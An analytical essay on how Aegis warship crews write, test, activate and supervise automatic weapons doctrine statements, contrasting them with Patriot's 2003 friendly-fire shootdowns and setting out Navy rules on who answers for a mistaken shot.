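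The right balance also depends on how many real missiles the ship faces. Suppose that in a quiet month one friendly jet that sends no reply meets the example statement and no missile does. The only shot the ship fires is a mistake. In a saturation attack, 20 missiles and one such jet might meet the statement, so one target in 21 is a friend. The computer applies the same conditions in both cases, and losing the jet is just as bad, but during the attack, not firing would expose the ship to 20 missiles. Dividing doctrine into saturation and non-saturation sets lets the captain accept the risk of hitting a friendly jet during an attack without accepting it for the whole deployment.

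A captain who approves the example statement wants to shoot down missiles, but has authorized fire at low, fast, closing tracks that are within a particular sector and send no friendly reply. The fighter in the fourth row meets those criteria, so the ship would be acting within the captain's authorization if it fired on the fighter, even though the captain never wanted that.

### Patriot and rules that other people wrote

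During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot, a land-based air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F-18. Like Aegis, Patriot could fire automatically, but its crews had far less say over the conditions under which it did so.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of how its crews and automation had failed. He once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the rules for the automatic mode came from, and the engineer said they had been adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where it is much more likely to misidentify a track.

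When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot units fired at Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode was largely "all-or-none" and gave operators few ways to influence its logic. A crew could turn it on or off but, unlike an Aegis captain, could not tell it to treat one sector or kind of target differently.

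After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. They could not add a condition to the rules, so units stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the units below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed the F-18. On an Aegis ship, the captain could have used Auto SM to keep the preparation automatic while holding back the shot.

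Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, says that Patriot's automation reflected the intentions of its designers and testers, while Aegis doctrine reflects those of the ship's captain. He adds that the officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, while Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage.

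The contrast is sound, but Scharre overstates it. Engineers decide which conditions an Aegis statement can contain and how the computer works out whether a track is closing. Specialists ashore may also influence the settings. Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* reports that the captain of the destroyer USS Carney praised a network of technicians who supported the ship remotely while it fought in the Red Sea. If they suggest the numbers in a doctrine statement, the captain may be approving a rule that he or she did not devise and could not easily improve.

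Even so, the captain can refuse the suggestion or change the number. The Patriot lieutenant could do neither, because other people had set the rules years before. If an Aegis ship shoots down a friendly jet flying at 480 knots, an investigator can ask the captain why the minimum speed was 450.

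## Reviewing, testing and approving a statement

The captain can answer that question only if someone worked out, before the captain approved the 450-knot minimum, what it would let through. On an Aegis ship, this is the doctrine review board's job.

### From draft to approval

In the months before a deployment, the board's officers and senior enlisted sailors consider the missions they expect, intelligence assessments and what they know of the region, then recommend statements to the captain. According to Scharre, the captain alone is responsible for establishing the doctrine, so the board only advises.

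The board can get its technical facts from the ship's combat system manual. Naval Sea Systems Command's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B, Associated Detail Specification* (2002), since replaced by a newer specification, set out what such manuals had to contain. The U.S. Navy barred the volume meant to help crews develop doctrine from including recommendations on how to use the system in a tactical situation. The board could learn from that volume how well the ship engages low, fast missiles, but not whether 450 knots was a sensible minimum speed. SWOS also warned future captains that class manuals are not always fully accurate for a particular ship.

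Everyone on the board works for the captain, so it has the same weakness as the ship's own review of battle orders. Outsiders may catch some errors. During advanced training, the U.S. Navy puts tactics instructors aboard who look for improvements "at the individual, system or doctrine level". "Doctrine" here could include doctrine statements or mean only doctrine in the ordinary sense. The Defense Department's review of autonomous weapons covers a weapon's design, not the rules a crew later enters.

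Little about this process is public. Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from Galluch, who may have been describing how a good board works rather than a typical one. There seems to be no public thesis or audit of how well crews check their statements. The nearest technical paper, *Combat System Application of Change‐Tolerant Technology* (2008), covers rules engines in two Navy combat systems. A rules engine keeps decision rules separate from the rest of a program so that people can change them without rewriting it. The paper's proposals are about how engineers develop such systems, not how a crew should check a rule.

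### What the captain should be able to answer

Before approving a statement, the captain should know which tracks would meet it, including harmless ones. It also helps to know how many of the conditions each kind of harmless aircraft would fail to meet. In the earlier example with five tracks, the airliner failed to meet only the height condition, so one badly wrong height reading would have been enough for the ship to fire on it.

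The captain also needs to know how the statements overlap. A package of 12 statements contains 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), which a board can check over several weeks but a captain can't check in an evening. Even a check of every pair may miss a problem if the board looks only for tracks that meet both statements at once, because one statement can change a track so that it meets another. Suppose an identification statement labels as hostile any aircraft that leaves the airway near an enemy coast, and an Auto-Special statement triggers automatic fire on hostile tracks within 12 nautical miles. Neither looks dangerous to airliners on its own, but an airliner that detours around a storm would be labeled hostile under the first statement and, if within range, fired on under the second.

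The board also has to consider failed inputs. Five of the six conditions in the earlier example require the ship to measure something, such as speed, but the sixth requires the absence of a friendly IFF reply. If the ship's IFF equipment breaks down, every friendly aircraft nearby meets the sixth condition at once, and the statement becomes more dangerous even though no one has edited it. None of the conditions Montgomery lists concerns whether the ship's own equipment is working. A captain could cover the gap with a pre-planned response that requires the watch to switch off the statement as soon as IFF fails, but this works only if the watch notices the failure. The board should be able to start from the manuals, because the U.S. Navy's old specification for them required a description of what the combat system can still do with selected equipment out of action.

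Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected a longer list of 565 questions, in 13 groups, in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, and suggested that commanders use it as a checklist before an operation. One group concerns whether a mission lasts so long or covers so wide an area that earlier risk assessments no longer hold, which is a good question to ask about any doctrine statement. The list is not specific to Aegis, though, and would take more than nine hours at one minute per question, so the board would have to pick out the few dozen that apply.

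### Testing with the key at red

When the ship arrives in the region, the crew tests its weapons doctrine on the real aircraft and ships there. The Fire Inhibit Switch makes this safe, because no weapon on the ship can fire unless someone has inserted a key in the switch and turned it to the right, which changes a red light to green. With the key at red or removed, Galluch told Scharre, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". This protection is in the hardware, so it works even if the crew wrote the statements incorrectly.

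The crew then activates the statements, leaves the radar running for some time and sees which passing tracks the system would have fired on. If one of those tracks is a helicopter that delivers mail every morning, the board can rewrite the statement that selected it. The test also includes local conditions the board could not have reproduced in port, such as false radar returns and pilots' habits.

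A test with no false matches is good news, but it proves less than a crew might think. Suppose that 1,500 aircraft tracks pass during the test and none of them meets the statement. If each harmless track has a probability p of meeting it, the probability of seeing no matches is

(1 − p)^1,500

A statement that would fire on about one harmless track in 500 still has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the captain left it active while another 1,500 harmless tracks went by, the ship would almost certainly fire on at least one of them. If the captain activated it for an hour in which only ten harmless tracks passed, the chance of firing on one would be about 2%.

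Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the tracks are independent samples of the traffic the ship will meet later. The crew learns little more from seeing the same airliner fly the same route on 40 days than from seeing it once.

The ship also cannot shoot during the test. If a real missile appeared, turning the key to green would also arm every Auto-Special statement under test, unless someone switched them off first.

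### What the test leaves out

The test checks whether a statement would cause the ship to fire on something harmless. It shows almost nothing about whether the statement would catch a missile, because nobody is shooting at the ship. To test that, the crew has to use simulated tracks, and a simulated missile flies the way its programmer expected a missile to fly. Hawley told Scharre that the Army had deceived itself in this way about its Patriot crews, who trained in a "sham environment" and did well because the scenarios were easy.

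Peacetime traffic is also more orderly than wartime traffic. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner and a fighter took off in close succession from the same airfield. Scharre argues that the crew's daily operations had not prepared them for that combination and could not have. An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for gaps in the statements and choosing weapons that exploit them.

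Since Scharre wrote, the Navy has acquired a lot of wartime data. After the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles in October 2023, ships in the Red Sea began sending home accounts of each engagement, along with recordings from their radars and combat systems. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) describes specialists reviewing this material, recommending new ways to configure the ships' systems, and building the attacks into the training of the next ships to deploy. A review board could in principle run a draft statement against those recordings and count the missiles it would have missed. It is not publicly known whether boards do this. The results would apply mainly to the weapons used by the Houthis, the Yemeni group behind the attacks.

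*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes something similar for autonomous weapons in general. Commanding officers would sign "advance control directives" before an operation, after their forces had prepared and tested them in a simulated battlespace. The first directive for a weapon might take a lot of work, but the military would build up a library and update it with new performance data. This would give a captain much more evidence than a few quiet days with the key at red, though the quality of that evidence would still depend on how well the simulation represented the enemy.

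### Are careful habits enough?

Researchers call organizations that run complicated and dangerous operations with very few accidents high-reliability organizations. They attribute this success to well-trained people, constant attention to what might go wrong, and a habit of learning from near misses. Scharre cites the US submarine force, which lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The Navy then began inspecting every safety-critical part throughout a submarine's life, and in 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under that program.

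Scharre thinks the Aegis community works in much the same way, and cites the test on arrival as part of his evidence. Hawley, who harshly criticizes the Army, agrees that Aegis crews have an advantage because they use the system every day and find out how well they are doing. He described the Navy's Aegis leaders as "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes. The Navalist's "Profound Simplicity, Part I" traces this caution to Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, the first Aegis project manager, whose motto was "Build a Little, Test a Little, Learn a Lot". But Meyer's methods governed engineers who developed the system over many years, whereas a review board has a few months and its members will move on to other jobs.

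The sociologist Charles Perrow makes the pessimistic reply in *Normal Accidents*, the book that gave the theory its name. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and if each step quickly triggers the next, people have no time to intervene. Accidents are therefore "normal" in the sense that careful management can make them rarer but can't eliminate them. Scharre recounts that the political scientist Scott Sagan expected the safety record of American nuclear weapons to support the optimists, but found a "long series of close calls" and reluctantly sided with Perrow.

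Scharre concludes that good procedures lower the accident rate without bringing it to zero, and he limits his praise of Aegis to peacetime. In 2018 he wrote that nothing like the Vincennes shooting down an airliner had happened again in nearly 30 years. That claim is now out of date, because the Gettysburg attacked two friendly jets in 2024. The long quiet period was also weaker evidence about doctrine statements than it seems, since Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with none active, and an inactive statement cannot cause a shootdown.

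The comparison with submarines has another weakness. An inspector can check a submarine part against a technical specification, but no specification gives a review board the correct minimum speed, because that depends on what the enemy fires and who else is flying. Perrow's side has the better argument on overlapping statements, because each statement a board adds for a special case may interact with the others. Scharre grants that extra rules make a system harder for its users to understand.

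### When approval becomes a formality

All of this assumes that the captain really examines the statements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a paper on AI systems that plan and act with little human direction, notes that a rising approval rate can mean that a system has become more reliable or that approving its recommendations has become routine. Once officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. The paper recommends recording how many recommendations people reject and why.

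The paper is not about Aegis, but the same thing could happen between a captain and a review board. A captain with one hour to review 30 statements has two minutes for each. If the board is good, the captain will find nothing wrong for months and may begin to skim, and the board would then be choosing the conditions for firing under the captain's name.

The problem is harder for a captain who takes over a ship with statements already in its computer. Admiral Caudle, the 34th Chief of Naval Operations, tells new captains in a letter they must sign that each is now "the single accountable officer for everything in your unit". That includes any statement a predecessor approved for reasons the new captain has never heard. Public sources do not show whether a new captain must reapprove the statements. A record of rejected drafts would help, since it might show that the previous captain rejected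 a minimum speed of 550 knots because of one missile. If that missile is no longer a threat, the new captain can raise the minimum.

Software can also change after the test. The Navy sent Aegis updates to ships already in the Middle East after another strike group had tried them, according to Navy Times. *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (Defense Daily, 2025) reports that naval forces there had used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make quick tactical and software updates. That is about once every eight days across the whole force, though a single ship would not have received a software change each time. The pace has since increased. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), the admiral in charge of these systems credits automated testing with helping his office judge quickly whether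 an update is ready for a deployed ship.

Such testing can show that the new software works, but the strike group that tested an update may not have been running another ship's doctrine statements. If an update changes how the computer estimates the speed of a faint track, "over 450 knots" may cover different objects than it did before, even though the wording hasn't changed. The safest course is to repeat the test with the key at red. A captain who expects missiles that night may be unwilling to disable the ship's weapons for a test, and would then have to rely on the old results or leave the statements off and have the watch engage targets manually.

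## Activating a statement and supervising it

An Aegis ship normally sails with its doctrine statements off. Captain Galluch told Scharre that a crew is "never driving around with any kind of weapons doctrine activated" unless it expects a fight. An approved statement therefore has no effect on how the ship fires until someone activates it. That person decides much closer to the attack, often knowing things the review board could not have known.

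### Who may switch it on

According to Scharre, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this authority to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing, as part of official orders.

The written delegation matters because captains have to sleep. The slower of the two missiles in the earlier example takes 81 seconds to fly from the horizon to the ship. If the captain needs two minutes to wake up and reach the combat information center, the missile will reach the ship before the captain gets there. Without a delegation, the tactical action officer would have to meet that attack with no statements active and only whatever authority to fire the battle orders give.

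Permission to fire is narrower than permission to activate a statement. An officer with permission to fire can look at the track before deciding, but an officer who activates an Auto-Special statement authorizes shots at every track that meets its conditions, including tracks that have not yet appeared, until someone switches the statement off. A captain might sensibly let an officer fire but not activate statements, or let the officer activate Auto SM but not Auto-Special. No real delegation seems to be public, so it is unclear how finely captains divide this authority.

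Scharre counts the captain's long experience among the main differences between Aegis and Patriot, but a captain who delegates the decision gives it to a tactical action officer, who has less experience. The course for these officers is three months of classroom and simulator work, according to Stottler, Davis and colleagues (2007) in *Designing and Implementing Intelligent Tutoring Instruction for Tactical Action Officers*. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained the destroyer USS Carney in the Red Sea, told reporters that anti-ship ballistic missiles came so fast that he had to have "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, according to Nieberg (2024) in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*.

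Moving the authority to fire up the chain of command also carries a risk. After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18 in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defense. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission, so the decision in effect stopped Patriot from defending against them. The Iraqis happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so no one was harmed as a result.

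### When to switch it on

Galluch had two practical reasons for waiting. First, a crew can launch a missile quickly by hand, and if it has already built and tested its statements, it can activate them in seconds. Second, an active statement helps the ship little on a quiet day and could make it fire by mistake. He said captains constantly balance readiness to fire against the risk of firing by accident.

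He activated the statement because a watch of ten or twelve people can miss incoming missiles when they have other fighting to do. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," he said, but he accepted that an attack can overwhelm the watch.

It is hard to know when that is about to happen. Sailors don't know when they have missed a missile, so an overloaded watch may feel in control. The tactical action officer would probably do better to activate the statement on an outside sign, such as a report that the enemy has launched several missiles, than to wait until the crew is visibly struggling.

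Galluch's rule also works best when fights are rare and short. In August 2026, Lieutenant Connor Keating argued in *Concepts of Operation*, a series from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), that ships under threat from missiles and drones may now have to stay at heightened readiness for hours, days or longer. He pointed to recent operations in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. If a captain expects a fight every day for a month, Galluch's condition is met the whole time. Keeping Auto-Special active throughout would put every friendly aircraft that flew nearby at some risk, even though the attacks might last only a few minutes in total.

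### Five shots in a simulator

At the Aegis training center, Scharre watched a crew work through all four settings. Galluch played the captain, and qualified sailors sat at the same consoles they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre describe what he saw but not record the exact commands.

Galluch began with a manual shot. The crew put a simulated track on the screen, and he told them to target it. Three sailors worked out the firing solution, reporting aloud as they finished each step. Galluch then ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key in the Fire Inhibit Switch to green. Galluch gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. By Scharre's watch, the process took well under a minute. The tactical action officer turned the key back to red right after the launch.

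For the second shot, the crew activated Semi-Auto doctrine. The computer produced part of the firing solution, which cut the time by more than half. Scharre gives no time for the third shot, which used Auto SM.

The crew then activated Auto-Special with the key still at red, so nothing could launch. A track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor announced that the missiles were away. The crew immediately turned the key back to red. On the fifth shot, the crew again let the computer fire, but Galluch then ordered them to abort. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile was destroyed in flight and disappeared from the radar.

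Scharre felt cheated at first because he had expected the sailors to lean back and watch. He then realized that they did not trust the automation and that this was the point.

But Galluch could already see the track when he ordered the key to green, so turning it was a decision to shoot at one particular target, much like pressing the fire button under Auto SM. In a saturation attack, the key would have to stay at green while new tracks appeared, and nobody would make a separate decision about each one. The demonstration showed how fast Auto-Special is, but the crew never had to supervise it in the conditions that justify using it.

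### Setting the times against an attack

The comparison of these times with the 81 seconds available uses one minute for the manual shot, 30 seconds for Semi-Auto and five seconds for the handful of heartbeats. As before, both the incoming missiles and the ship's missiles are assumed to fly at 600 knots.

| Setting | Time to fire | Distance from ship when one missile is intercepted | Four missiles handled in turn |
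|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 60 seconds | 1.7 nautical miles | The ship fires at one before the others hit |
| Semi-Auto | 30 seconds | 4.2 nautical miles | The ship fires at two before the others hit |
| Auto-Special | 5 seconds | 6.3 nautical miles | The ship fires at all four within 20 seconds |

All three settings can deal with a single missile, though a manual shot that took the full minute would leave no time for another if it missed. The 1,320-knot missile arrives in 37 seconds, so that manual shot would come too late, but a Semi-Auto shot would leave about seven seconds to spare.

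The table's figures are for a crew that finishes one engagement before starting the next. A real crew has several people at several consoles and can overlap the work, so it should do better. The manual and Semi-Auto figures are also upper limits. On the other hand, the sailors in the simulator knew that each track was a target because Galluch had told them so, and they had no other tasks.

Robertson's account of combat provides a rough check on the table. He said that the Carney's crew took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish against a ballistic missile, including judging whether it was inbound and within reach and making sure that nobody was on deck where a launch could injure them. At that rate, four targets handled in turn would take 36 to 80 seconds. An experienced crew might therefore manage without Auto-Special in an attack where the table suggests it could not.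 But Robertson did not tell reporters which setting the ship used, and a ballistic missile does not come skimming over the horizon, so the warning time is different.

### Command by negation

While a statement is active, the tactical action officer supervises the computer much as he or she already supervises people, through what the Navy calls command by negation. Stottler and colleagues explain that watchstanders decide what their jobs require, state what they are about to do, and do it. The tactical action officer acknowledges correct decisions, overrules wrong ones, and orders whatever the watchstanders have left out. The tactical action officer still makes the major decisions, such as engaging an aircraft.

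The Navy uses a similar idea for whole fleets. In a 1986 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Captain P. J. Doerr defended "command by exception," arguing that no one person could control a battle in detail once fast weapons had cut decision times to tens of minutes. A supervisor in a ship's combat information center may have only seconds to decide.

Stottler and colleagues built software to teach command by negation at the Surface Warfare Officers School. The student sits at a simulated console and speaks orders into a microphone while the software plays the rest of the watch. The simulated sailors are programmed to make mistakes, at three levels of difficulty, because the student would have little to do if they did everything right.

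One lesson teaches the range at which the ship should query an aircraft. At the first level, a simulated sailor announces the query at the correct range, and the student only has to acknowledge it. At the second, the sailor says nothing when the aircraft reaches that range, and the student has to notice and request the query. At the third, the sailor announces the query at the wrong range, and the student has to correct the mistake. If a student who is still learning the lesson does nothing, the screen shows a plain blue bar, then increasingly specific hints, and finally the exact action to take.

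A supervisor therefore has to know everyone else's job well enough to notice when something has not happened. Even then, the supervisor cannot catch some errors. For example, a watchstander may falsely report that an aircraft answered a query on a radio circuit that the tactical action officer cannot hear. The designers did not use false reports of this kind because the student would have no way to catch them, but they could occur on a real ship.

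The same three cases arise when the computer takes the watchstander's place. The computer may fire at a missile, and the supervisor lets it. It may not fire at a missile that comes from outside the statement's sector, and the supervisor has to notice and order a manual shot. Or it may fire at a friendly jet, and the supervisor has to stop it. But a sailor announces an intention first, which gives the supervisor a moment to say no. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the only announcement that Scharre mentions came after the launch. The screens may have shown something sooner, but five seconds is not long to read it, understand it and object.

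The training software had trouble with speed as well. For a later set of exercises on anti-ship missiles, the designers relied more on pausing the scenario automatically when a student fell behind. They also limited the software to cases with clear right answers. The instructors kept ambiguous cases for a fully crewed simulator, where students could discuss them. The designers expected that instructors might disagree about the correct choice in these cases, which probably include a fast, low jet with no transponder reply.

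### What the watch still controls

Under Auto-Special, the watch has four ways to affect a shot.

| Control | What the watch can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Track identity | Correct a wrong label before the ship fires | Has no effect if the statement does not test the label |
| The key | Turn it to red and block every launch | Blocks shots at real missiles too |
| Hold order | Call for the ship to stop firing | Someone has to hear the call and work a control |
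| Abort | Destroy a missile in flight | Someone has to recognize the mistake within seconds |

Correcting a label is the least disruptive of these because it leaves the rest of the ship's defense running. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that several qualified sailors help identify each track and can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Whether a corrected label prevents the ship from firing depends on how the captain wrote the statement. The invented statement with six conditions tested the IFF reply but not the assigned identity, so the watch could label the jet friendly and the ship would still fire.

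Under manual control, a sailor can obey a hold order by not pressing the fire button. Auto-Special fires without anyone pressing a button, so the order has to reach whoever can turn the key or stop the engagement at a console. Spoken orders can fail, as the Gettysburg's cease-fire calls did in 2024.

Whether an abort succeeds depends on how long the ship's missile is in the air. In the earlier example, the friendly fighter with the lost transponder reply was 8 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots. A missile flying at 600 knots would reach it in about 27 seconds, and one flying at 1,800 knots in about 13. Within that time, someone has to recognize that the track is friendly, speak up and get the button pressed, and the command needs a few seconds to work.

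Patriot crews could also destroy a missile in flight, but this is of little use if they think the shot is a good one. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to destroy the missile before it hit the F-18. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He believes the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged the jet, because they had fired at a false ballistic missile track and the missile's own seeker then found the F-18.

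The watch also has to do some of its work earlier. The Carney's crew checked that the deck was clear in the seconds before each launch. Under Auto-Special there may be no time for that check, so the crew would have to clear the deck before the key goes to green and keep it clear until the key goes back.

### How supervision fails

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked for help with a question raised by the Patriot shootdowns: "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

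Hawley, whose laboratory took on the question, doubts that anyone can do it reliably. People find it very hard to stay alert through long uneventful periods. When something does go wrong, they are slow to notice because the computer has been doing the work, and then slow to understand it. He interprets the "minute of panic" as the crew rushing to rebuild its understanding of the situation. A long run of success makes this worse, because operators stop making checks that have never found a problem. This kind of error is usually called automation bias, which *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations.

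Hawley had described these dangers in a 1992 working paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

Training also contributed, and the Army's own inquiry criticized it for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that crews trained this way become brittle in the way the software is, handling situations they have practiced but failing in unfamiliar ones. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

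Real threats were also very rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days of the war, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Crews across the whole force would have seen about four false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who approved every alarm would usually have been right, and would have had hardly any practice at rejecting one. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000, there would have been 41 false alarms, and approving every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five.

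Requiring a person to approve each shot does not solve this. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator approved firing on a misidentified track. A sailor at the fire button under Auto SM could make the same mistake.

Crews can also trust a system too little. Hawley warns that in a saturation attack, operators who supervise too closely may not give the automation the freedom it needs, and may themselves be overwhelmed. Scharre was impressed that the key went back to red after every shot, but Hawley's warning gives reason to be less so. The habit did no harm with one simulated target, but with 20 missiles on the way, the person turning the key could become the slowest part of the ship's defense.

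*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on the people who buy and write military software. It examines the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, as well as an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, which closer attention at the console would not have fixed. This is consistent with Hawley, who also criticizes how the Army develops its systems, but it means that better supervision would prevent only some of these accidents.

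### Do the Patriot findings apply to Aegis?

CSET finds that Patriot and Aegis have very similar automatic functions and differ mainly in how the services use them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, whereas Navy training and staffing favored human decisions. Aegis crews also leave weapons doctrine off most of the time, so they have had less opportunity to slip into trusting it. Hawley also credits them with the advantage of using their system daily.

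Daily operations give a crew plenty of practice at tracking and identifying aircraft but almost none at supervising Auto-Special with the key at green, because careful captains avoid that situation. A crew that excels at the everyday work may therefore be new to the task that matters most in a saturation attack.

A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it is "a miracle" if a ship's team stays together from basic training through deployment, because sailors leave for new assignments. He also said that the systems a combat information center relies on go down regularly. Stottler and colleagues found that the school used its simulated consoles for demonstrations but not in daily teaching, which they attributed to staff turnover.

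Hawley's findings on vigilance seem the most likely to carry over, since they concern human attention and have little to do with Patriot's design. If anything, conditions at sea are worse. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, describes watchstanders who often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. Cordle, in *Toward a Navy Fatigue Management Program*, a July 2026 article by a retired Navy captain, recalls when surface officers took pride in fatigue. He thinks the Navy may finally be changing but still has much work to do.

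The findings on trust apply less well to the Navy, because in its worst case the crew erred even though the system's information was correct. According to CSET, Aegis on the Vincennes correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Sailors who distrust the system can reject correct information as well as wrong information.

A human supervisor who applies the same test as the computer also adds little. A 1991 Navy training manual that CSET quotes warns sailors that their IFF equipment may be faulty and advises them to get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. A watchstander who followed that advice would treat a friendly jet with a dead transponder the same way the example statement does.

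## What the regulations say about who answers

Suppose the ship fires on that jet while the captain is asleep. The captain approved the statement three weeks earlier, the tactical action officer switched it on under a written delegation, and nobody on watch stopped the shot. Under the Navy's rules, the captain answers first, but the rules do not excuse anyone else or give a formula for dividing the blame.

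### What a captain can hand over

The U.S. Navy's *The Commanding Officer*, chapter 8 of Navy Regulations, makes the captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the captain of some or all of it or another regulation provides otherwise. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the same article.

A captain may delegate authority to subordinates "for the execution of details", as long as no law or regulation forbids it. Delegating does not reduce the captain's responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. The tactical action officer in the example could properly activate the statement without waking anyone, and the captain would be as responsible for the ship as if he or she had been standing at the console.

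The word "details" probably limits what a captain can delegate. Activating an approved statement when missiles appear seems like a detail, because the captain has already chosen the conditions for firing. An officer who writes a new Auto-Special statement in the middle of the watch is choosing what the ship may shoot at, which seems like more than a detail. In the practice Scharre describes, the captain can likewise delegate activation but remains solely responsible for establishing the doctrine.

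The article also makes the captain's authority "commensurate with" his or her responsibility. A group commander who dictated the minimum speed in a doctrine statement would upset that balance, because the captain would answer for a number he or she could not change. The captain could disobey, but under the next paragraph of the article, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a captain who departs from orders does so on his or her own responsibility and must report it immediately to the officer who gave them. The same paragraph stresses the captain's duty to take "all necessary and appropriate action" to defend the command. A captain who turned on Auto-Special against orders as 20 missiles approached could cite that duty but would still have to justify the decision.

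### What the watch owes

The Navy's standard organization instruction, OPNAVINST 3120.32D (U.S. Navy, 2012), sets out how ships organize their watches. It lists the tactical action officer among the ship control watches, along with the officer of the deck, who runs the bridge watch. It has a separate entry for the command duty officer.

Chapter 8 of Navy Regulations applies, "where pertinent", to captains and to people standing the command duty, so a tactical action officer who is not also the command duty officer may fall outside it. On that reading, the officer does not have anything like the captain's absolute responsibility, but still answers for how he or she used the authority in the captain's written orders.

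The instruction also covers logs and how one watch relieves another, which both matter when a doctrine statement is active. If the watch changes at 1:45 and the ship fires at 2:00, the officer in charge at 2:00 did not activate the statement and may not know why someone else did. A log entry giving the reason would help that officer decide whether to leave the statement active, and would later help an investigator work out who knew what.

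The consequences of breaking the instruction depend on which rule is broken. Rules printed in uppercase italics are general orders, and a sailor who violates one may face criminal charges under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces. For violations of other rules, the instruction calls for "timely disciplinary or administrative action". All of these rules are internal to the Navy, so the family of a pilot killed by mistake could not base a claim against the government on a breach of them.

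Many of the most important duties in this example come from the captain's own orders. Suppose the ship's IFF equipment fails at 1:50, and a pre-planned response requires the watch to switch off the doctrine statement when that happens. A watchstander who notices the failure and does nothing has disobeyed a clear order. Without that requirement, the watchstander may have had only a general duty to be alert, and an investigator would look harder at the captain who left it out. The captain is accountable either way, but a well-drafted pre-planned response makes it easier to find fault with someone else.

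### Accountable, at fault, or guilty

Accountability comes with a position. Admiral Caudle's letter makes each captain the "single accountable officer" for the unit, and that accountability applies before anything has gone wrong. Fault, by contrast, depends on what a particular person did or failed to do, compared with what that person should have done.

The sleeping captain is accountable for the shot without any further evidence. An investigator would need more evidence to find the captain at fault, such as a test on arrival in which friendly jets met the statement's conditions and the captain did nothing about it. A junior sailor might be at fault without being accountable for the ship. Nobody may have been at fault if the review board, the captain and the watch all did careful work and the jet's transponder failed.

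The Navy can respond in several ways, each with its own test.

| Response | Test | What might meet it in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of command | A superior has lost confidence in the captain's ability to command | The captain cannot explain why the minimum speed was 450 knots |
| Administrative action, such as a letter of caution or a poor evaluation | A superior judges that someone's performance fell short | The tactical action officer activated the statement on a vague report |
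| Nonjudicial punishment | A commander finds it more likely than not that someone committed a minor offense | A sailor skipped an IFF check that the battle orders required |
| Court-martial for dereliction of duty | Prosecutors prove each part of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt | An officer knew that IFF had failed and that orders required switching off the statement, but left it on |

An admiral can remove a captain without proving a crime, because removal is mainly a judgment about whether the captain should command the ship in the future. The captain is not responsible for what happens after removal, but remains responsible for what happened before it. Administrative action also requires no offense, and a letter of caution can be meant purely as instruction.

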